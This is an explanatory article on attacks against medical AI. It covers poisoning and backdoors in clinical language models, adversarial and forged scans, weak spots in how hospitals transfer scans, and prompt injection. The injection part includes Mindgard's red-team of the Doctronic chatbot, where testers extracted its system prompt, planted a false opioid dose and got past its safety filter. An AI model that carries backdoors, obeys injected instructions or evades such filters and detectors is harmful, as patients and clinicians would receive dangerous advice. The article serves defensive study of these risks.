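An attacker with access to a model file can use model editing, which changes selected weights to replace one stored fact with another. Researchers developed it partly to correct outdated facts, but it can insert false ones just as well.

By 2024, two teams had shown this on medical topics. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, another team used both poisoning and editing on a public clinical model and tested the altered models with questions about breast cancer. Standard measures of answer quality barely distinguished them from the clean model.

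Hospitals that download an open model often fine-tune it before use, but fine-tuning may not remove tampering. In a 2024 study, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in language models and then applied the usual safety training. According to Goh and colleagues, the backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it.

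Later work makes this result less certain. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, partly because the Anthropic team did not insert its backdoors during the initial training.

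Yang and colleagues found the newer Llama-3.3 70B more susceptible than the Llama-2 models. Fine-tuning on clean local records may weaken a backdoor, but a hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't test whether it has.

### Hospitals that train a model together

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends a coordinator only the changes to the weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates and sends back the new model. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the coordinator from inspecting the data behind an update. A malicious hospital, or someone who has broken into an honest one, can poison the local data or send a false update.

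Suppose that five hospitals propose changes to a single weight of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 20. The mean is

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 20) / 5 = 4.8,

so one hospital has pulled the shared model far from what the other four proposed. The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the last hospital had sent 20,000. Methods that limit the influence of extreme updates in this way go by the name of robust averaging.

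The median fails if attackers control three of the five hospitals, because they then control the middle value. A single attacker can also shift the median while staying within the normal range. If four honest hospitals send 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, their median is 1.0. An attacker who adds 1.3 moves it to 1.2. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and training takes many rounds, so small shifts could add up to a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers tuned their updates to pass as legitimate, but still recommend robust averaging as the main defence for federated learning, which makes sense for stopping crude attacks.

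Robust averaging can also exclude an honest hospital. The update of 20 might come from a children's hospital whose patients differ greatly from those elsewhere. The median discards this update as it would an attack, and the finished model may then work badly for children. The coordinator could compare the model with and without the update on a separate set of children's records. If only that hospital has such records, the coordinator must either trust the hospital or accept a model that has learned little from its patients.

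### Checking the data

Provenance records show where each example came from and who changed it. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers who fine-tune a model on EHR notes document which source systems and periods the notes came from. If a source later turns out to be corrupt, the developer can then find every model that used it. But an insider can submit a false scan from a genuine scanner through an authorised account, and its provenance record will be valid. Training in-house doesn't solve this, because the hospital's own staff can still supply false examples. Signed model files are also limited, because a signature reveals only changes made after signing, and a developer can sign a model without knowing that it was poisoned.

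Auditors can also inspect a random sample of the data. If a fraction *p* of the records is poisoned and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 500 poisoned records in a million, *p* is 0.0005. An auditor who checks 1,000 random records has a 1 − 0.9995<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 39%, chance of finding at least one poisoned record, and would need to check about 6,000 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned record they read. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance with 1,000 records falls to about 5%. Random audits are impractical for the text used to train a large language model. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, an auditor would need to read roughly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned ones, assuming that the clean documents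 were of similar length.

Filtering automatically removes suspicious examples. A filter for nonsense would probably catch documents full of random tokens, but it could miss a fluent article with false medical claims, which looks much like a true one. Goh and colleagues suggest choosing datasets with more human-moderated content. That should reduce ordinary errors, but moderated sites are also vulnerable to attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues replaced. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model responses chosen by the attacker without including them in the training text, so a filter that searches for those responses would find nothing.

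### Detecting a backdoor in a trained model

Some detectors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an example. Poisoned images may produce different activations from clean ones even if the model gives both the same label. In September 2026, Tamang tested a combined score that gives equal weight to two such detectors, spectral analysis and activation clustering. Spectral analysis finds the direction in which the activations of one class vary most and ranks images by how far they lie from the class average in that direction. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class.

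On the chest X-rays, the combination ranked poisoned images above clean ones almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Tamang then repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures. The score was above 0.96 when he poisoned 1% or 5% of the pictures, but it fell to 0.545 when he poisoned 10%, so the poison was harder to find at the highest level. The backdoor still worked in 97.2% of tests at that level.

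The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. Let *q* be the target class's original share of the whole collection, and *p* the share of the collection that the attacker poisons and moves into that class. The poisoned part of the class is then

*p* / (*q* + *p*).

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so the result is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, which is over the limit. For the X-rays it was only 28%. Tamang confirmed that clustering flagged no pictures, but he did not verify the cause or explain why spectral analysis failed. Spectral analysis may have failed because it measures distance from the class average. If half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned pictures, so both are equally far from it.

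The detectors also raised false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged at least 3% of the pictures. The attacker in these tests used a plain, visible trigger and did not try to evade detection, so the good result on X-rays is probably a best case. Both methods need access to the training data and the model's internals, which a vendor may not share with a hospital.

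Yang and colleagues tested defenses against poisoning in language models. Poisoned fine-tuning tended to produce larger changes to the weights, but a hospital with only one model has no reference for what is normal. Shrinking the largest changes cut the rate of successful attacks on X-ray advice from 100% to 72% but helped less on some other tasks. The team also rephrased each question to see whether the answer changed. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks by about 43 percentage points on average. When they included rephrased questions in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 points, and for Llama-3.3 70B it disappeared. Using another model to check the answers did not help, because GPT-4's accuracy in telling malicious answers from clean ones was below 1%.

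Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models on the same case and investigating when one begins to disagree with the rest for a particular group of patients. They have not tested this method against poisoning. The method would miss a fault that all the models share, for example because their developers built them on the same open model.

### Checking the answers against known facts

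Alber and colleagues instead checked what the model wrote. Their tool compares its statements with a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It flags statements that don't match the graph, whether they come from poisoning or ordinary mistakes. In a simulation, the tool caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. It runs on ordinary computers and works with any language model, so a hospital could use it without access to the weights or training data.

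About one harmful passage in twelve still got through. Staff would also soon ignore the check if it flagged many true statements. New treatments are a likely source of false alarms because they may be missing from the graph. The check could also miss advice that is true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, the graph may correctly link ibuprofen to pain relief, but the check would need the patient's record of kidney disease to flag the advice as unsafe.

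An attacker could target the graph itself. Many biomedical knowledge graphs draw their relationships from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether malicious AI-written text could corrupt these graphs. A graph that experts maintain by hand should be harder to poison, but it will take longer to include new findings.

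### Retraining after an attack

The surest repair is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model from scratch. To do that, the developer must know which examples are poisoned and still have the rest. A hospital that bought the model usually can't retrain it, so it depends on the vendor. A vendor that built its product on someone else's open model may not have the original training data.

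Developers can avoid some of this work by returning to a version from before the poisoned data arrived, if they know when that was. In federated learning, a bad update affects every later round because the other hospitals train on top of it, so the coordinator would have to return to the last clean version and repeat the later rounds without the attacker.

The old model's output also needs checking before anyone trains on it. If a poisoned AI scribe has written false findings into patients' notes, a new model trained on those notes can learn the same errors from what look like genuine hospital records.

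## Altered scans and measurements

A model that nobody has tampered with can still give a wrong answer if an attacker changes the scan or blood result it receives. An adversarial example alters a scan too slightly for a person to notice, so it misleads only the model, and a radiologist who looks at the image can catch the mistake. If the attacker instead adds a convincing false tumour or removes a real one, the scan misleads the radiologist too.

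### Small changes that mislead only the model

An image model turns pixels into a score. Someone who has the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the score, and by how much. These slopes together make up the gradient, and the attacker uses them to nudge every pixel in the harmful direction. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, name two common ways to do this. The simpler one, the fast gradient sign method, computes

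*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*. ∇<sub>*x*</sub> is the gradient with respect to the pixels, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each value in the gradient, and *ε* is the most that any pixel may change. The other method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel has changed by more than *ε*, the method reduces the change to *ε*.

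A simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows why tiny changes are enough. If the attacker moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a permitted change of 0.02, that is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel has changed by about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. But if the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a drop in the score from +1 to −1 cuts the estimated chance of a clot from 73% to 27%.

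Random noise of the same size would have little effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, the typical shift is 0.02 × √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This calculation assumes a linear model, but neural networks often behave almost linearly over such small changes. A developer who tests a model on grainy scans therefore learns little about how it would perform under attack.

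### What the attacker must know and reach

The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. An attacker without the weights can send the model many images, record its outputs and train a substitute. Gerhart and Iyangar cite research in which images that fooled a substitute also fooled the original. Limiting the number of queries slows this down. A model that only accepts images from a hospital's own archive is harder to query from outside, although an attacker might be able to buy the same product.

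The attacker must also alter the image between the scanner and the model, unless they submit it themselves, as a clinic does with an insurance claim. Ordinary processing may remove the change before the model reads the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so a brightened pixel can cancel out a darkened one. Printing the image and scanning it again adds noise. An attacker who knows the processing steps can look for changes that survive them, but if the attacker has to guess, an attack that worked in the laboratory may have no effect in the hospital.

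### Making models harder to mislead

In adversarial training, developers create altered images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Gerhart and Iyangar report that this cut successful attacks by 58%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 12% and training took 1.8 times as long. When they combined it with compression and filtering of the input, the model blocked 72% of altered images. Their figures are weak evidence because the experiment they describe in detail is about poisoning, on five classes of skin lesion, and they don't give the size of the pixel changes in their tests of altered images. They also report that the combined defence reduced accuracy by 3%, but that the model kept 89% of its original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%.

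This trade-off matters to hospitals because it would raise every patient's risk of a misread scan, although very few patients are likely to be attacked. If the 12% means percentage points, a model that once read 95 of 100 scans correctly would now read 83 correctly.

Unlike adversarial training, certified robustness gives a guarantee, within stated limits, against attacks that the developers didn't try. The proof is short for the linear model above. No permitted change can move the score by more than 2.0, so a scan that scores 2.5 is guaranteed to stay above a threshold of zero, but a scan that scores 1.5 is not.

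Large networks need other methods. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the model gives that answer for at least a share *p* of noisy copies, the answer cannot change while the alteration is smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*).

A share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With *σ* at 0.25 and *p* at 99%, *R* is about 0.58. The attack in the linear example has size √(10,000 × 0.02²), or 2.0, so it falls well outside the guarantee. More noise would extend the guarantee but also hide the fine detail the model needs for a diagnosis.

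The guarantee covers one image, one model and alterations up to a stated size. It doesn't mean that the original answer was right. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because developers estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies. It doesn't protect against a false tumour, which changes a small group of pixels by far more than the stated size.

### Adding and removing tumours

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could add lung nodules to a full CT scan, or remove them, without a person editing the images. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and fills it with generated tissue that matches the surroundings. It then adds noise to hide the blur and pastes the cube back. The team trained one network to add nodules and another to remove them, using a free collection of 888 scans. Each network took 26 hours to train on a single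 graphics card.

Three radiologists, unaware that the scans had been altered, diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and judged 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. A prize-winning lung cancer model did no better. After being told about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. This second test included only five scans with added nodules and five with removed ones, so a single reading changes either rate by almost seven percentage points.

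The generated tissue made the fakes harder to recognise. When the team instead pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake.

An attacker no longer has to train a network to forge a medical image. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing image editors that follow written instructions, including products from Google and OpenAI, to produce 60,000 forged chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. Half had a lesion added and half had one removed.

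### Whether radiologists notice

Newer experiments mostly use images that AI generated from scratch. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that used X-rays made with ChatGPT and with RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator from Stanford. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives further figures for the same study. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a University of Edinburgh test that also included CT, MRI and ultrasound. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used newer image models from OpenAI and Google.

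| Study | Radiologists | Images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie | 182 | 20 AI-made, 10 real | 75.0% of AI-made, 83.4% of real |
| RSNA and Diagnostic Imaging | 17 | 132 AI-made, 132 real | 74.8% of all images in the ChatGPT set, 70% in the RoentGen set |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 1,280 AI-made, 320 real | 45.0% of AI-made, 92.4% of real |

The readers in the table knew that they were looking for fakes. Before the researchers told the 17 radiologists about the AI images, they asked them only to rate the images' technical quality and then to say whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven mentioned AI-made images. The radiologists identified the medical findings about equally well in fake and real X-rays, with around 92% accuracy, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

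Half of Wang's images are closer to altered scans, because the team made them by giving the image model a normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age and asking it to add a disease. Radiologists identified 34.0% of these images as fake, compared with 56.1% of those generated from text alone. When the team then placed each image a radiologist had missed next to a real X-ray showing the disease, the radiologists picked out the fake about four times in five.

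This suggests comparing scans could help in practice, since hospitals often have a patient's earlier ones. But Wang's team compared the fakes with X-rays of other people, and did not test whether a patient's own earlier scan would expose a forgery. Four-fifths of the images in the main test were fake, which may have made the readers more suspicious than they would be at work.

It is unclear which type of scan is easiest to fake. In the Edinburgh test, which used just 30 images in total, radiologists recognised 91% of X-rays but only 70% of CT images. In another experiment, *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists each rated 180 brain images and scored the real ones as only marginally more realistic than the AI-made ones.

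### Blood results, heart traces and sensors

A risk score may use only 20 laboratory values and vital signs. With the same average weight and permitted change as the linear image model, the score could move by only 20 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.004. An attacker would therefore have to make large changes to a few values. A clinician may be less likely to notice these than a forged scan, because a false number has no odd edges or texture. Staff may question a plausible but false kidney result only if it differs sharply from the last one or doesn't fit the patient's condition.

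An attacker can also falsify test results to get a chosen patient scanned. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, which could lead a doctor to order an MRI. A repeat test on a fresh sample would probably reveal the falsification, unless the attacker controls the laboratory's system and changes the second result too.

An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, resembles an image in that it contains many numbers, so small changes can add up. A ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 readings a second per lead contains 60,000. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) produced altered traces that misled a model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms. They had to smooth the changes because ordinary methods left square-edged marks that no heart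 would produce.

An attacker who falsifies a continuous sensor's readings has to keep them consistent over time. Software can easily reject a glucose value that doubles within a minute, but a slow rise over an hour could look like the effect of a meal. An automated insulin pump would respond to that rise with more insulin. A finger-prick test measures glucose independently of the sensor.

### How a scan travels through the hospital

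Hospitals exchange scans in a format called DICOM. Each file contains the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the spacing between slices. The computer that controls the scanner sends the files over the hospital network to an archive, where radiologists and AI models get them. An attacker who controls the archive can alter every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans that radiologist opens. CT scans usually travel uncompressed, according to Mirsky and colleagues, so compression would not remove a small change made in transit.

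Mirsky and colleagues tested this route at a hospital, with its permission. One night they waited until cleaners opened the doors, then spent 30 seconds connecting a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They could control the computer by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that used an encryption protocol but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

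The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not turn on encryption between these machines. Some archives didn't support it, and hospitals also have old scanners that can't use it. Some managers wrongly assume that an archive with no direct internet connection doesn't need encryption. The test was done in one hospital by 2019, so it can't show how common the fault is now. Encryption would have stopped the device from reading or changing the scans in transit, but it would not stop someone who already controls the archive.

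### How realistic the threat is

*Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) concluded that image generators could not yet produce highly realistic X-rays. Radiologists in its experiment recognised 74% of fakes individually and sorted 96.7% of all images correctly when they voted as a group. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) adds that the study RSNA announced documented no change in patient care.

Doctors base a diagnosis on symptoms, blood tests and earlier scans as well as the new image, and a false finding has to fit them all. This is a better reason to doubt the threat from forged scans than image quality is. An attacker with enough access to forge a scan could also cause harm in simpler ways, such as by locking the archive.

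People who take the threat seriously can answer that radiologists at work are not looking for fakes and don't decide each image by a vote. Some treatment also relies on the scan alone. The radiologists in Mirsky's study thought a third of the cancers added to scans needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

Removed findings seem more worrying than added ones. A false tumour leads to more tests, any of which may reveal the mistake, while an erased tumour gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. In Mirsky's study, the warning helped radiologists much more with added nodules than with removed ones.

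### Detecting forgeries from the pixels

Chen and colleagues trained a detector that classified 99.2% of images correctly when the forgeries came from editing tools included in its training, and 93.9% when some of the tools were new. The detector performed much worse when Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, later tested it under conditions meant to resemble hospital use. It rejected 40% of genuine scans, and its accuracy was 77% on forgeries from an unfamiliar family of editing tools and 59% on images distorted by resizing, printing or recompression.

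Chen and Feng then let the detector keep notes on its errors and write its own image-analysis tools, and kept each change only if it passed a separate test. In their best results, accuracy on undistorted images rose from 76.5% to 87.9%, and the detector accepted 80% of genuine scans, up from 60%. At that rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would still get about 200 false alarms a day. Staff would probably stop reading the alarms before they reached one for a forged scan.

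A detector can limit false alarms by comparing each new image with known genuine ones. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, gave 3,000 genuine X-rays a suspicion score *s* and then calculated, for each new image *x*,

*p* = (1 + number of genuine X-rays with a score of at least *s*(*x*)) / 3,001.

The detector flagged an image if *p* was at most 0.05, which means that no more than 149 of the 3,000 genuine X-rays looked at least as suspicious. On average, this flags at most 5% of genuine images, but only if new images come from the same kind of source as the 3,000. In the main test, the detector caught 4,677 of 5,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays (4.8%). On genuine X-rays from a different collection, it wrongly flagged 568 of 957 (59.4%).

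JPEG compression weakened the detector too. The chance that it scored a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image fell from 98.7% to 84.1%. The team also simulated a fraudster who used another AI model to choose the best 20 fakes from 1,000. The chosen images passed an automated quality check more often, but were no more likely to pass both that check and the forgery detector. The simulated fraudster could not see the detector's scores. A real one who could test images against the detector would probably do better.

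Shahriyar and colleagues conclude that a hospital or research archive needs a record of where an image came from, because pixels alone can't prove that anyone examined a patient.

### Signing scans at the source

A digital signature can help show whether a scan has been altered. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the signed one. Someone who later erases a clot from an archived scan changes its hash and cannot make a new valid signature without the scanner's secret key.

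NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the DICOM standard, already defines a signature that the machine creating an image can add to show that nobody has altered the pixels since. However, systems that support the signature do not have to add it. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen the feature in use in an archive, although some suppliers offered it.

A signature also has no effect if nobody checks it. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) requires systems that claim to follow its basic signature rules to check signatures wherever possible. If a hospital also accepts unsigned scans, an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature. But refusing unsigned scans could delay urgent care when a patient arrives with images from an old scanner. Software that legitimately compresses or crops a scan breaks the signature, so the hospital would need to keep the original or have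 the software sign the new version.

The standard's base rules for signatures don't specify which parts of the file to sign, so a signature may cover the pixels but not the patient's name. According to NEMA's list, the rules also still allow the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same hash under either one, so a hospital should choose one of the newer SHA-2 functions that the standard also permits.

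No signature can protect against a compromised scanner. If malicious software on the scanner's computer adds a tumour before the computer calculates the hash, the scanner signs the false image and every later check of the signature succeeds. Another signature in the standard, which NEMA ties to a technician's or doctor's login or smart card, has the same weakness. It shows who approved the image, but that person saw only what the compromised computer displayed. Staff would need independent evidence to discover the forgery, such as a second scan on a different machine or a biopsy that finds no tumour.

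## Hidden instructions and false evidence given to language models

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a scan, but a language model also reads text, much of it from people outside the hospital. One sentence added to an otherwise genuine referral letter can change the model's answer. The sentence may be an instruction, such as an order to leave out a diagnosis, or false evidence, such as an invented guideline.

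### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's chart, the software joins several texts into one sequence of tokens, usually the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt) followed by the doctor's request and the documents. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats. A command in a referral letter in the chart therefore enters the same calculation as a command from the developer.

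Database software can receive commands and data separately, so it can store a patient's name that looks like a command without running it. Language models have no such formal separation, as Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues note in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026). Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give the system prompt priority. These measures make the model more likely to follow the system prompt but do not guarantee that it will, and an attacker can try to imitate the markers.

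Telling the model to disregard every instruction in a document would not work either. If a surgeon asks the family doctor in a discharge letter to stop a drug, the model's summary has to include that request. False evidence is even harder to handle because it need not contain any instructions. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to judge whether a guideline was real.

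In direct prompt injection, the user writes the instruction. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and list every patient with HIV. They distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards with role-play, hypothetical questions or unusual wording. In indirect injection, the command is in material such as a letter or web page, and the user may be an honest doctor who doesn't know it is there.

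### Changing what a patient asks

A third party can also alter a user's message before it reaches the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) simulated this with 12 invented patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The study ran each case three times per model with an injection and three times without, giving 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

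The team added the injected text to the message in which the patient asked for treatment. Some injections promoted red ginseng or an opioid as suited to the patient's complaint. Others cited invented studies and guidelines in favour of dangerous drugs, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of the controls. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 dialogues after the patient asked about safety. All six failed injections were against Claude 3 Haiku, which never recommended thalidomide.

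The paper's results by level of harm don't match its list of cases. With nine injected dialogues per case, the list implies 27 dialogues at moderate harm, 36 at high harm and 45 at extremely high harm, but the paper reports 27, 45 and 36. The team probably swapped the last two groups, which wouldn't change the overall result. Three of the failures were in the thalidomide case and three in cases about coughs, so the correct figures would be 42 of 45 for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 for high harm.

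In October 2025, the team tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three flagship models. It succeeded in five of five runs against GPT-5, five of five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, since an attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all six that the team tested.

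Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change the patient's message, for example through a malicious browser extension. An extension with that much access could probably also change the answer on the screen without tricking the model. The study is therefore better evidence of how models treat false text than of how an attacker would deliver it.

### Commands in letters and images

Letters are an easier route because hospitals expect to receive them from outside. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and gave them to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In one attack, they put a false style guide in the middle of the letter, with an instruction to be reassuring. The model's summary of one unaltered letter included a kidney cancer, but its summary of the altered version contained only general reassurance.

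Two doctors later judged a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those that omitted findings. Readers can't tell from a fluent summary alone what it leaves out. A doctor who had also read the letter might notice that the summary didn't mention the cancer, but hospitals use summaries so that doctors don't have to read everything.

Another attack made the model recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. When the text was disguised as one of the institution's own rules, the attack succeeded in 35 of 50 letters. In 30 of the 50, the model's answer mentioned a prescribing note from the institution, which might alert a doctor. When the attack used control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input, the model recommended nifedipine every time and never mentioned an instruction.

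An attacker can also write the instruction on an image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. The researchers asked the models to describe each image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, on the image itself or on the image before it.

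In 594 attacks, the success rate ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. It followed instructions in faint or tiny writing about as often as those in large, clear writing. Faint instructions were much less effective on the two Claude models, perhaps because the models could not read them. These models date from 2024, and the attacks covered only 18 patients.

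Unlike the forged scans in Mirsky's study, these images still show the tumour. A radiologist who opens the scan can see it, so the attack is most dangerous when nobody opens the scan, for example when a model summarises a folder of images from other providers. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive such images on unprotected discs.

### False documents in a retrieval collection

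A letter usually affects one patient, but a false guideline can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software typically converts the question and each stored document into lists of numbers, then fetches the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. An attacker can make a document more likely to be retrieved by writing it in the words a doctor is likely to use.

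In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that answers questions about chest X-rays by fetching similar X-rays and their reports from a collection. They assumed that the attacker could add image-report pairs through the collection's normal updates but could not change the model. Their most damaging pairs combined an image with a plausible report that contradicted it.

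The team measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of real findings that the system reports. For the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5, the score fell from 58.0 to 47.1 out of 100 under a mixed attack, although the paper's abstract gives 51.4 as the lowest value. False images alone did not reduce the score. The mixed attack made answers worse in general, so a hospital that tests its system regularly might notice it, but a false document about one drug would be harder to notice.

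*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models on direct injections and poisoned documents. Another model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Without defences, direct injections produced seriously harmful answers (graded 3 or 4) in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Poisoned documents did so in 2% to 64% of cases. Models with extra medical training were often worse than general ones. But the two kinds of attack used different medical questions, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap.

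More than a quarter of the grading model's verdicts were unusable, and the team counted them as unsafe, so the higher rates may be exaggerated. The test also began with the poisoned document already in front of the model. The risk per question in a working system is roughly

*P*(harm) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(harm if retrieved).

Llama-3.1-70B gave seriously harmful answers in 37.5% of cases when it was given a poisoned document. If the software fetched that document for one question in ten, the average risk would be about 3.8% per question. For a document about a rare disease, the average risk would be far lower, but the risk to the few patients who have the disease could still be close to 37.5%.

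### The Doctronic test

Doctronic is a US telehealth company whose public chatbot questions patients before they see a doctor. In January 2026, shortly after Utah began a pilot that lets Doctronic's AI renew some prescriptions, the British security firm Mindgard tested the chatbot. *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how Mindgard's testers, posing as users, first got the chatbot to print about sixty pages of its system prompts, which included the date the model's knowledge ended, June 2024.

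The testers then filled the gap with a fake bulletin from a regulator that doesn't exist. It set the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin at 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual amount, and the chatbot accepted it. Other false bulletins led it to repeat a vaccine conspiracy theory and to give instructions for making methamphetamine. Its safety filter closed chats on harmful subjects, but the testers could reopen them through the site's search function.

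Next, a tester posing as a patient with chronic back pain asked only for the standard dose and requested a consultation. The chatbot wrote a structured note for the doctor that recommended 30 mg every 12 hours. The note did not show that the dose came from the patient. If a patient had openly demanded a triple dose, the doctor would have had an obvious reason to refuse.

The false dose also remained after the conversation ended. Doctronic stores the note and adds it to the system prompt in the same user's later chats as medical history, so a user could delete the original chat, start a new one and find the false dose already there. The hijacking had therefore also corrupted a stored record.

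Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic on 23 January. Doctronic closed the support request two days later, and closed it again on 29 January after Mindgard warned that the problem remained. In its account, published on 3 March, Mindgard states that it requested no prescriptions and affected no real consultations, so the test can't show whether a doctor would have accepted the dose.

Doctronic and Utah's AI office replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the Utah system can only renew drugs the patient already takes, from a list of 190. It can't change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and it checks doses against outside databases. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* also notes that the testers used the public chatbot. Pavelle told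 Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, regardless of what is written in a note.

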